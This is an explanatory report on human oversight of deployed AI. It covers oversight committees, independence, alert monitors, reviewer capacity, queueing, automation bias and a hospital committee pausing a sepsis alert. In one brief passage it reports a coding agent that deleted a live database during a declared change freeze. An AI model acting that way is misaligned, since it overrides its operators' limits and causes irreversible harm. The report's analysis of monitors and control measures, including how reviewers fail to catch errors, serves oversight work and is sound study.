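# Human oversight bodies for deployed AI systems: independence, review capacity and escalation

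## What an oversight body does, and how much it can review

An oversight body for an AI system is a board, committee or named officer with a standing duty to judge how the system behaves and to advise or decide on changes to it. Hospitals, police forces, social media companies and AI developers have such bodies, under various names. They sit above automated monitoring, which is software that checks a deployed system's inputs, outputs or performance and raises an alert when a case or trend needs a person's attention.

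Software monitors the conversations because no staff could read a million of them a day. People decide what counts as bad behaviour, settle the cases on which reviewers disagree, and choose whether to change the system or switch it off. Whether this works depends on whether the people at the top can act against the wishes of those who run the system, and on how many alerts a person can read properly in a day.

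### One alert, followed upwards

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines, and a second program, the monitor, scores every conversation for signs of dangerous advice. A father asks how much fever syrup to give a four-year-old, and the chatbot gives him the dose for a twelve-year-old. The conversation's score crosses the threshold set by the company, so the monitor adds an alert to a queue.

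Forty minutes later a first reviewer, a pharmacist on shift, opens the case. She checks the dose against the chain's written rules and marks the answer as a real error. A colleague disagrees because the father mentioned the child's weight, and the dose might be within the rules for a very heavy child. Because the reviewers disagree, the case goes to a senior pharmacist for adjudication. He sides with the first reviewer, then searches the logs and finds thirty-one similar answers, all from the nine days since the last update.

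At that point he can ring the father, but he has no authority over the chatbot. He escalates the case, which means passing it to someone with more authority. Here that is the chain's medicines safety committee, which serves as the oversight body. It can leave the chatbot running, stop it from answering questions about children, restore the previous version, or switch it off. It may also conclude that the written rules were vague about weight, and rewrite them. If its next meeting is three weeks away, somebody needs the power to act before then.

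Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe this sort of chain as a control loop, the kind of feedback a thermostat uses to hold a room at a set temperature. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide, and intervene. The intervention changes the system, so they go back to monitoring.

The oversight loop has at least three layers, which run at different speeds. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks at many outputs together, often over days or weeks, and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In the radiology example, the radiologist overrides a wrong output, a clinical safety officer reviews the emerging pattern, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient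 groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. An intervention in one layer can consist only of flagging a problem to the next, as the senior pharmacist did.

The same authors list the conditions for the loop to work. For monitoring, overseers must have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. For intervention, they need authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible and not too burdensome. When the group tried its template on a hiring system, it found that responsibility could get lost between two formally designated overseers. The scheme can therefore find gaps in how oversight is designed, but the group has not measured whether organisations that use it prevent more harm.

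### The interventions and their price

An intervention is any action taken on a deployed system. Four of them come up again and again.

Restriction limits what the system may do, or for whom. The pharmacy chain could filter out all questions about children's doses, probably within hours. But this would also block correct answers, and some parents who would have got one would guess instead. The filter would also have to recognise every way of asking about a child.

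Rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. It is quick if the company has kept the earlier version and everything connected to the chatbot still works with it. But it also brings back every fault the update fixed, and it does not undo what the system has already done, so thirty-one families still have the wrong dose written down. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important property of an automated action, because it "converts an error into a cost". One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025, during a declared freeze on changes. The company recovered the data from a stored snapshot; restoring an older version of the agent would not have recovered any of it.

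Retraining changes the model by training it further on new examples. Of the four, only retraining aims at the fault rather than its effects. It is slow and takes engineers, computing time and a fresh round of tests, since a retrained model can go wrong in new places. Ghanem lists retraining or replacing a model among the decisions that people must always make, arguing that an attacker who can shape the training data can shape the model. For a security system that learns from newly collected data, Ghanem also calls for a test by an independent party as well as the owner's signature.

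Suspension switches the system off until someone decides to restore it, which stops both its harms and its benefits. People then have to take the work back, and they may be out of practice. Gaube and colleagues warn that reliance on AI erodes the expertise needed to oversee it, and an organisation needs that same expertise when the system is off. Committees still suspend systems, as one hospital's committee did with a sepsis alert.

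Waiting for retraining also does harm. The chatbot gave thirty-one wrong answers in nine days, or about three and a half a day. If retraining takes three weeks and the committee does nothing else in the meantime, it accepts about seventy more. A sensible committee would combine the measures, restricting the chatbot today, rolling it back tomorrow and retraining it over the month. But restricting the chatbot and waiting affect different people. The product team immediately sees lost use and complaints from a restriction, while the families who would have received the next seventy wrong answers do not know who they are.

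### The standard behind the monitor

A monitor produces a score, but it cannot determine what the score should measure or what the threshold should be. Those decisions require a reference standard, the written statement of acceptable behaviour or performance against which people judge a system. For the chatbot, the standard consists of the dosing rules and the threshold.

Ghanem explains that people have to own this document because every automated check compares an output with some stated property and cannot tell whether that property was the right one. If the dosing rules leave out weight, a monitor built on those rules will pass answers that get weight wrong. Adding more monitors does not obviously help. In an experiment the paper discusses, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus collected 48 versions of one program, written from a single specification by coding agents running 23 different models.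 The versions often failed together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Majority voting among the versions substantially reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter to bank supervisors better known as SR 11-7, calls for adjusting or redeveloping a model whose results keep falling outside "predetermined thresholds of acceptability". Setting the numerical part of a standard in advance matters because a team that picks its threshold after seeing the results can always pass.

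Standards go out of date even when nobody changes them. One cause is drift in the data. If the manufacturer of the fever syrup doubles its concentration, the chain's rule, written in millilitres, becomes wrong, though neither the chatbot nor the monitor has changed. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*. They point out that a model's performance can decline in this way while the usual technical measures, such as processor and memory use, look normal. They also found that the mechanisms in those studies rarely connect signals from a running system to an accountable person.

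The other cause is drift in use. Suppose pharmacy counter staff start asking the chatbot questions and reading its answers out to customers. The committee approved a source of general information, but the chatbot is now doing something close to dispensing. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, describes several changes of this kind: a decision-support tool that in effect makes the decision because everyone defers to it, a tool for summarising documents that someone starts using to rank them, and a supplier's routine update that triggers no new review. In each case, the approval stays on file although the system or its use has changed. Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still shapes the same decision, at the same risk, as when the board approved it. The essay gives no figures on how often approvals become outdated, but the mechanism is hard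 to dispute, and monitoring against the old standard would not reveal the change.

### Independence, in four parts

Someone has to be willing to say that the standard is out of date or that the chatbot should be switched off, and the people who run the chatbot may not want to hear it. An oversight body is independent when it is free from the people it oversees, and this independence has four parts that can fail separately.

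The first is appointment and removal. If the head of the chatbot business can replace the committee's members, they vote knowing this, and the power to remove probably matters more than the power to appoint. The second is money, which covers the members' pay and the budget for reviewers and outside tests. The third is information, which is the hardest for outsiders to check. Even a committee with distinguished members and a generous budget may see only the cases that management chooses to bring, and its members would not know what was missing. The fourth is the force of the committee's decisions. With advisory power it can only make recommendations, which the organisation may ignore, while with binding power it can make decisions that the organisation must carry out.

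Software engineers have a narrower version of the same idea. Ghanem explains that, under the standard IEEE 1012, those who verify software should be technically, managerially and financially independent of those who build it. These conditions do not give the verifier binding power, so a company can release a product over the objections of a verifier that meets all three.

Banks use models to price loans and measure risk, and many people inside a bank may have reason to defend a model that makes a business line look good. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the full text behind the SR 11-7 letter. It defines "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and "produce appropriate changes". Effective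 challenge depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. Their incentives improve when they are separate from the developers and their pay does not reward silence. Their influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the organisation and the backing of senior management.

A respected adviser with the chief executive's support may have more influence than a committee with a formal veto that nobody expects it to use. But management can quietly take away an adviser's standing and support, which it can't do with a formal power.

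The Federal Reserve and OCC also explained why a model's users are poorly placed to challenge it. Users concentrate on the parts that affect their own measured performance, and they seldom question a result that favours them. They may even conclude that the model is safe because its results have been good for the bank. The same would apply to a team whose chatbot is popular with customers.

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge almost unchanged. Challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it, though regulators can still act on unsafe practices or breaches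 of law. The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure, which puts less weight on formal separation than SR 11-7 did.

More important for this report, a footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf, as "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them through its own governance. The regulators who developed the idea of effective challenge have therefore not said how it applies to chatbots. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's note from July, the agencies were planning to ask the public for information on generative and agentic AI.

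### How many alerts people can review

Even a fully independent oversight body has to find the cases that matter. We can explain most of the difficulty with a small calculation.

If a system handles one million sessions a day and ten are harmful, a good monitor might catch 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the rest. It would then flag nine harmful sessions, miss one, and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Reviewers would receive about 1,009 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred would be real, because harmless sessions vastly outnumber harmful ones.

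At ten minutes each, a day's alerts take about 168 hours to review. A reviewer who spends six hours a day reviewing can get through 36 alerts, so the company needs about 28 reviewers on duty every day. If each works five days out of seven, the company must employ 39 reviewers, not counting holiday cover. A typical reviewer sees a real case about once every three working days.

The number of reviewers needed depends on the assumptions. Halving the false alarms lowers it to about 14, though a stricter threshold usually misses more real cases as well. Ten times the traffic raises it to 280. The amount of review needed also depends on the AI model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy, working alone, differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of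 the other's.

The oversight body itself can review far fewer cases. A committee that meets twice a month for three hours and gives each case twenty minutes can hear 18 cases a month. The monitor finds about 270 real cases in that time, so the committee hears at most one in fifteen, and someone else chooses which. Most of its influence therefore has to come through the standard it sets and the patterns that others report to it.

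### Why queues grow so fast

Twenty-eight reviewers are too few. The division behind that number works only if alerts arrive evenly and each takes exactly ten minutes. In practice, arrival rates and review times vary, and reviewers can't use idle time in a quiet spell to handle alerts that arrive in a busy one.

The simplest formula for this covers a single reviewer, with alerts arriving at random and handling times that vary:

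average time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of cases the reviewer can clear in an hour, and the time in the system runs from the alert's arrival to the decision. For a reviewer who clears 6 an hour:

| Alerts arriving per hour | Share of capacity in use | Average time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour |
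| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours |
| 5.9 | 98% | 10 hours |

Going from 5 alerts an hour to 5.9 adds 18% to the work and makes the delay ten times as long. At 6 an hour the formula no longer applies, because the queue never reaches a steady state.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed architecture for controlling AI agents, contains the version of this calculation for a team that shares one queue. Sharing helps a great deal. If all 1,009 alerts arrive during the six reviewing hours, just over 168 arrive each hour. A team of 28 reviewers clears exactly 168 an hour, so the backlog grows slowly. With 30 reviewers, alerts that have to wait do so for about five minutes on average. The backlog would grow again if two reviewers were off sick or if a faulty update set off a burst of alerts, and fast review matters most during such a burst.

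How long a wait is acceptable depends on what happens during it. *SARC* defines the "reversibility window" as the time in which someone can still undo an action before that becomes harder or more expensive. If the average wait is longer than the window, escalating to a person achieves nothing, and the architecture requires the system to treat the action as refused. That rule suits an agent waiting for permission to make a payment. It helps less in the pharmacy case, where the alert had been in the queue for forty minutes when the father poured the syrup and the window closed. Whoever sets the escalation rule also needs to set the staffing, because a more sensitive rule sends more cases to the same people.

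An organisation short of reviewers can always clear its queue by spending less time on each alert. At thirty seconds an alert, two people could clear the whole day's thousand, and the dashboard would show no backlog even though they had properly reviewed almost none of them. The design in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) addresses this with a fixed cap on total review time, for example 100 hours a week, and leaves the remaining alerts visible in the queue. For the imaginary company above, such a cap would cover about one alert in twelve. That coverage looks terrible, but the company can see the shortfall and debate it, which it could not do if reviewers had skimmed every alert.

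*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further by having the organisation set a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds that limit, the system must slow down, pause its low-priority agents, or get more reviewers. Product teams are unlikely to welcome this, so the rule probably needs an oversight body with binding power to enforce it.

The alternative is to select what people review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that reviewing every action at the same depth reduces the scrutiny each one gets. It cites a 2025 result in which targeted escalation caught about 15% more true problems than blanket oversight, at the same false-alarm rate of 1%. The gain is modest, and someone must take responsibility for deciding which sessions nobody will read.

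### Whether the reviewers are really reviewing

Reviewers can still fail even when there are enough of them and they have enough time. One cause is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (errors of omission).

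A wrong AI rating can make human reviewers much less accurate. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 40 mammogram cases, 12 of which carried a deliberately wrong AI rating. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but the very experienced readers still got more than half of these ratings wrong.

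Effort also affects how people review AI output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Alert queues tend to have the same problem, since a reviewer can dismiss an alert with one click but has to fill in a form, and perhaps have an awkward conversation, to escalate it.

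The AI developer Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the prompts in which the agent asks permission to act. Most of these prompts are for harmless commands, so the figure proves little on its own. A better test is how people respond to dangerous commands. Hyrax, a software vendor writing about Anthropic's trial, reports that testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was arguing for automatic approval as the default. Still, the decline within a session is what one would expect as people tire.

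People can trust a machine too little as well as too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Automation bias appeared in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. False alarms are a common cause of too little trust.

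For someone reading alerts, that second danger may be greater. In the example above, a reviewer who dismisses every alert unread will be right 99.1% of the time, so accuracy figures would not reveal that the alerts went unread. Errors of omission do not appear in the queue, because nobody looks at sessions that were not flagged.

The way to find out is to plant cases whose answers are known. Ghanem builds planted faults into a list of conditions for real review, each with something an organisation can measure:

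| Condition | What it requires | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task without the machine, and practises doing so | Unaided catch rate on planted faults |
| Time | The window for a decision is longer than a competent reviewer needs | Median review time against the window; length of the queue |
| Information | The evidence, its origin and the machine's uncertainty are in front of the reviewer | Audit of decision records for missing fields |
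| Judgement before verdict | The reviewer records a view before seeing the machine's | Share of decisions with such a record; rate of disagreement |
| Vigilance | The reviewer regularly meets planted faults and varying reliability | Catch rate over time; override rate against the machine's known error rate |
| Organisational independence | Reviewer and accountable owner stand outside the team that builds or runs the models | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
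| Authority to halt | A tested way exists to stop the system in time | Time to halt in drills |

The fourth condition rests on a result from probability. Let b be the chance that the system makes an error on a given case, and t the chance that the checker misses it. If b and t are unrelated across cases, the share of cases with a missed error is the average of b times the average of t. If both tend to be high on the same cases, the share is larger by the covariance of b and t, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Suppose half the questions to the chatbot are easy and half are hard, and that b and t are both 2% on the easy ones and 18% on the hard ones. Each averages 10%, so if they were unrelated, 1% of answers would be wrong and unnoticed. Because they rise together, the figure is 1.64%. A monitor built from the same model as the chatbot is likely to find the same questions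 hard. A person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view also tends to make the same mistakes, and in experiments, requiring people to decide first reduced over-reliance.

An alert queue doesn't meet this condition, because every session in it has already been flagged. One fix would be to mix in unflagged sessions and hide which are which. Randomly chosen sessions would almost never include the one harmful session a day that the monitor missed, so the testing would have to rely on planted ones. The added sessions would mean more reading for a team that is already short of hours.

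Ghanem's paper reports no experiment of its own, and each organisation must choose its own thresholds. One of the paper's hypotheses, that auditing a sample of actions catches more errors at high volume than approving every action, has not been tested directly. The conditions also assume that reviewers want to find errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers working under a throughput target must be able to override the machine without harming their careers. That condition is not met if a reviewer's bonus depends on alerts closed per hour, however competent the reviewer is.

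The last row of the table, time to halt, is the easiest to test. In the pharmacy chain, it is the time from the senior pharmacist's search of the logs until the chatbot stops answering. If only the committee can order the halt and it next meets in three weeks, the time to halt is three weeks.

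## A hospital committee switches off a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, but early sepsis is easy to miss, so many hospitals run software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital, was running such software when it admitted its first COVID-19 patient in 2020. Its committee for clinical AI switched the alerts off between three and four weeks later.

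### The model and the committee

The software was the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems supplies with its electronic health records. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked at Michigan. Epic had built the model from the pooled records of three unnamed health care organisations, none of them Michigan Medicine. The model gave each item in a patient's record a fixed weight and combined the items into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculated every 20 minutes. A score of 6 or more alerted a nurse. Epic had decided what the model would count as sepsis, but the hospital operations committee chose the alert threshold from Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

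Michigan Medicine set up its AI committee, the Clinical Intelligence Committee, in 2018. The hospital system was one of the first academic medical centres to have such a body, according to *A crash course in AI*, an overview from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). In 2020 the committee's chair was Karandeep Singh, a physician who also studied prediction models. The published accounts of the decision do not name the other members.

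Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* describes the present arrangements, which may differ from those of 2020. Nine hospital units vote. Four handle clinical information systems for physicians, nurses, pathologists and radiologists. The others are the chief medical office, the innovation office, ethics, the IT department and the quality group. Epic has no seat. The committee meets monthly for 90 minutes and can call extra meetings. It can endorse a tool only if at least six of the nine units are present and every voting member present agrees. New models usually run for six months with their scores hidden from clinicians before the committee decides whether to use them on patients.

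Requiring unanimity favours caution when the committee considers a new tool, because one objector can keep it out. If the same rule applied to switching off a tool already in use, one member who liked the tool could keep it running. The charter has a procedure for endorsing or deferring a tool, but none for switching one off. The committee's formal power is also closer to advisory than binding. It makes recommendations, the IT department looks to it for guidance before committing resources, and anything that needs extra money goes to another committee. Silencing an alert needs hardly any money, which may have made it easier to switch off the sepsis alert in April 2020.

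### What the committee saw in April 2020

The main account of the decision is *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, including Singh. They attribute the failure to dataset shift, another name for drift in the data. Before the pandemic, a fever in a hospital patient was a reasonable sign of bacterial sepsis. On wards full of COVID-19 patients, it often meant the virus, but the model's weights had not changed. The model issued a run of spurious alerts, and the committee took it out of use.

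Singh recalled that nurses had reported a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable", according to *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* (Piatek), an article from the hospital's own news service. There is no sign that the committee had a fresh measurement of the model's accuracy, and it could hardly have had a good one three or four weeks into a new disease. Neither account mentions a vote, a dissenting member or an agreed number of alerts that would trigger action. Neither says how long the nurses had been complaining, so outsiders can't work out how long it took to halt the alerts after the first complaint.

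Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the committee had decommissioned the model, but a later study that Singh also co-authored uses the word "paused", which seems more accurate. The data that Kamran and colleagues analysed include scores for adult patients up to December 2020, so the software apparently kept scoring patients after the alerts stopped. This is a sensible way to suspend a model, because staff get immediate relief and the hospital keeps the records it will need to decide whether to switch the alerts back on.

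In the later study, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) took the model's scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and April 2020 and aligned them by the week of each system's first COVID-19 case. To count alerts, they applied Michigan's threshold of 6 to all four systems and allowed at most one alert per patient per day.

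| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The nurses were right about the volume of alerts. Over the six weeks from the first row to the fourth, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. An average hospital in the group went from about 40 alerts a day to about 57.

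The study did not measure accuracy, so it is hard to tell whether the extra alerts were false. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and even a perfectly accurate alert would have fired for more of them. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed a transfer to intensive care. But Wong and colleagues also pointed out that hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection. A nurse could therefore follow the wrong checklist even when the alert had correctly identified a patient in danger. This mismatch is a stronger justification for the pause than the number of false alarms, because nobody published a count of them.

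### How good the model had been before

The model was already performing poorly before the pandemic. Another Michigan team, led by Andrew Wong and again including Singh, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, as HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported. Sepsis developed in 2,552 cases. The team published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021, more than a year after the pause.

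The standard measure of such a model is the area under the curve, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%.

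From these figures we can work out the load on staff. Eighteen per cent of 38,455 stays is about 6,920 flagged patients, and the model caught 843 cases, so staff had to assess about eight patients for each case of sepsis. Singh gave the same number. (Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* printed 15, which does not fit the counts.)

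The figure of eight assessments per case, which might be acceptable for a deadly condition, assumes that staff assess each patient only once, after the first alert. It also counts an alert as correct if sepsis develops at any time before discharge. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reported from the study that staff who reassessed patients at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, would have to assess 109 patients to find one case.

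It also counts patients whom doctors were already treating. An alert might have helped the patients with sepsis whose antibiotics came late, but the model flagged only 183 of them. Staff assessed about 38 flagged patients for each of those 183. Antibiotics also came late in 40%, or about 680, of the 1,709 sepsis cases that the model missed. The model therefore flagged roughly one in five of the patients whose treatment was delayed.

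Kamran and colleagues examined this problem further in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. When they used every score up to discharge, the area under the curve was 0.87. When they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it fell to 0.62. When they also excluded every score produced after a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance. One reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics therefore raised the score, and the resulting alert reflected a suspicion the doctor already had.

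Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Singh did not accuse the company of miscalculating, but said they disagreed about definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, while the Michigan team used a definition closer to those used by federal health agencies. The hospital's definition seems the more useful reference standard, since staff need a warning before they have acted.

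However, a study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, found that patients got antibiotics faster and did better with Epic's warning system, according to Siwicki's interview with an Epic executive, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. The study took place in an emergency department, where the alert went to pharmacists as well as doctors and nurses. Even a mediocre score may help where somebody has time to act on it.

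### The options

The committee had four things it could do about the alerts in April 2020.

The committee could have asked to raise the threshold from 6 to 8, which was within Epic's range and would have immediately reduced the number of alerts. But a higher threshold would not have corrected the model's ranking of patients, which the pandemic had disrupted. It would also have missed more sepsis cases, and the model was already missing two thirds of them at 6.

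Finlayson and colleagues list retraining more often than any other remedy in their table of dataset shifts, which ranges from new scanners to changes in billing incentives. For unforeseen events such as a new disease, they list temporary deactivation or retraining, depending on the cause. Retraining requires many patients with known outcomes, and in early April the hospital had only a few weeks' worth. The mix of patients was still changing every week, so a model retrained on March data might have been inaccurate by May.

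A replacement would also have needed testing, and six months of silent running would have been too slow in an emergency. COVID-19 would also have set off the older alternative to a model like Epic's, a simple rule that counts signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat.

The remaining option was to suspend the alerts. The 2018–2019 data allow a rough estimate of the benefit lost. The model flagged 183 patients who were treated late, or about four a week. On the generous assumption that an alert would have sped up treatment for all of them, suspension meant later antibiotics for about four patients a week and dozens fewer alerts a day. The pandemic will have changed both numbers, and no study has measured what happened to sepsis patients after the pause. Still, switching off the alerts looks like the right decision given what the committee could know at the time.

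### Why a hospital may be unable to retrain what it buys

Even with enough data, Michigan Medicine could not have retrained the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the first version had static coefficients. Every hospital therefore got the same weights, and only Epic could change them. A customer could move the threshold or turn the alerts off. The problem is wider than sepsis. The University of Michigan Faculty Senate's *Medical Affairs Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) record complaints about how hard Epic's software can be to customise, and a remark that locally built systems are easier to control. But building systems locally takes a staff of data scientists, which few hospitals have.

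When the US Food and Drug Administration regulates a model as a medical device, the manufacturer may also need to submit a new application before making a significant change to an authorised version. Predetermined change control plans are meant to make this easier. As *From scanner to scalpel* explains, the manufacturer sets out the changes it intends to make and how it will develop, validate and introduce them. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of a sepsis device might get approval to retrain it every year on each hospital's own records, provided that each new version passes a stated test before release. The plan would not cover using the device to predict heart failure.

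Such a plan would have helped Michigan little in April 2020. It covers only foreseen changes, and it belongs to the manufacturer, so a hospital cannot use it to make a change the manufacturer does not want. Epic's model also did not need the agency's review before hospitals began using it, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, and there was no central system for reporting its failures. The only checks on the model from outside the company were those each hospital did itself.

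### The revised model

Epic released an overhauled second version of the model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and Epic can now tune it to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems, including Michigan, all of which had tuned the model first. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients.

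Michigan had the lowest score of the four, though its 0.82 was well above the earlier 0.63. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% of the patients flagged there had sepsis, so staff still assess about eight patients for each case, compared with four or five at the other three systems. The studies define sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough, but at Michigan the new version finds nearly twice the share of cases with the same number of assessments per case.

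The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice, because the model's early scores are unreliable without a blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases are counted as missed, the model detects about 42%.

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many more cases than it expected, and it would not learn this from the alerts it received.

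According to the same study, all four health systems were using the original model for live alerts before they adopted the new version, so Michigan Medicine had switched it back on at some point before November 2024. By then its own researchers had published two studies showing how poorly the model performed. The reasons for switching it back on are not public, and there may have been good ones, such as the end of the surge. But a decision to restore a system should be documented at least as thoroughly as the decision to switch it off.

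Suspending the alerts may also have become harder. The researchers wanted to test both versions silently, with no alerts reaching staff, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. As of August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### How many hospitals have such a committee

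In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used models of this kind, up from 66% a year earlier, according to ASTP's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a survey report from the federal office for health technology. TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes* reported from the same survey that 66% had a specific committee or task force to evaluate the models. Hospitals also reported checking models for accuracy (82%) and bias (74%), and evaluating or monitoring them after launch (79%).

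An earlier analysis, based on answers from 2023, found lower rates. According to MedTech Dive, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had done so for bias. A year's progress probably doesn't explain the difference. *Predictive AI Adoption Climbs as Hospitals Tighten Governance* notes that the overall rates in the official survey barely moved between the two years, while more hospitals said they had evaluated most or all of their models. The higher figures therefore seem to include hospitals that check only some of the models they use. Hospitals reported all of these numbers themselves, and a hospital that reports having a committee may not have given it the power to switch a model off. Nearly three quarters of hospitals named several bodies as accountable for evaluation, and a quarter named four or more, Healthcare Dive reported,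 so a nurse with a complaint may not know which one to call.

Michigan Medicine is a large teaching hospital with its own statisticians. A rural hospital with 25 beds can't fill nine voting seats, let alone test a model on tens of thousands of stays. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive models in 2024, compared with 86% of hospitals in a larger system. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that, among hospitals using these models, rural hospitals and those serving the poorest areas are less likely to check them locally. Large centres find the work hard too. In interviews at 15 medical centres, hospital leaders called sepsis tools complex and resource-intensive to run.

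One proposal is to ask less of small hospitals. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* sets out tiers of governance so that a hospital can aim for a level that suits its means. This is realistic, but a patient in a small hospital runs the same risk from a bad alert as a patient in Ann Arbor. Another proposal is to rely on the supplier. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals work through a checklist for dataset shift with the developer, which Epic's local tuning has made easier. But the supplier would then be evaluating its own product, and the gap between Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 and Michigan's 0.63 shows how much the results can depend on who chooses the definitions. Singh has argued for open-source models that outsiders can test easily and hospitals can turn off if they prove useless.

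Hospitals could also use each other's test results, but only to a limited extent. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A small hospital would do better to look at results from similar hospitals than at Michigan's.

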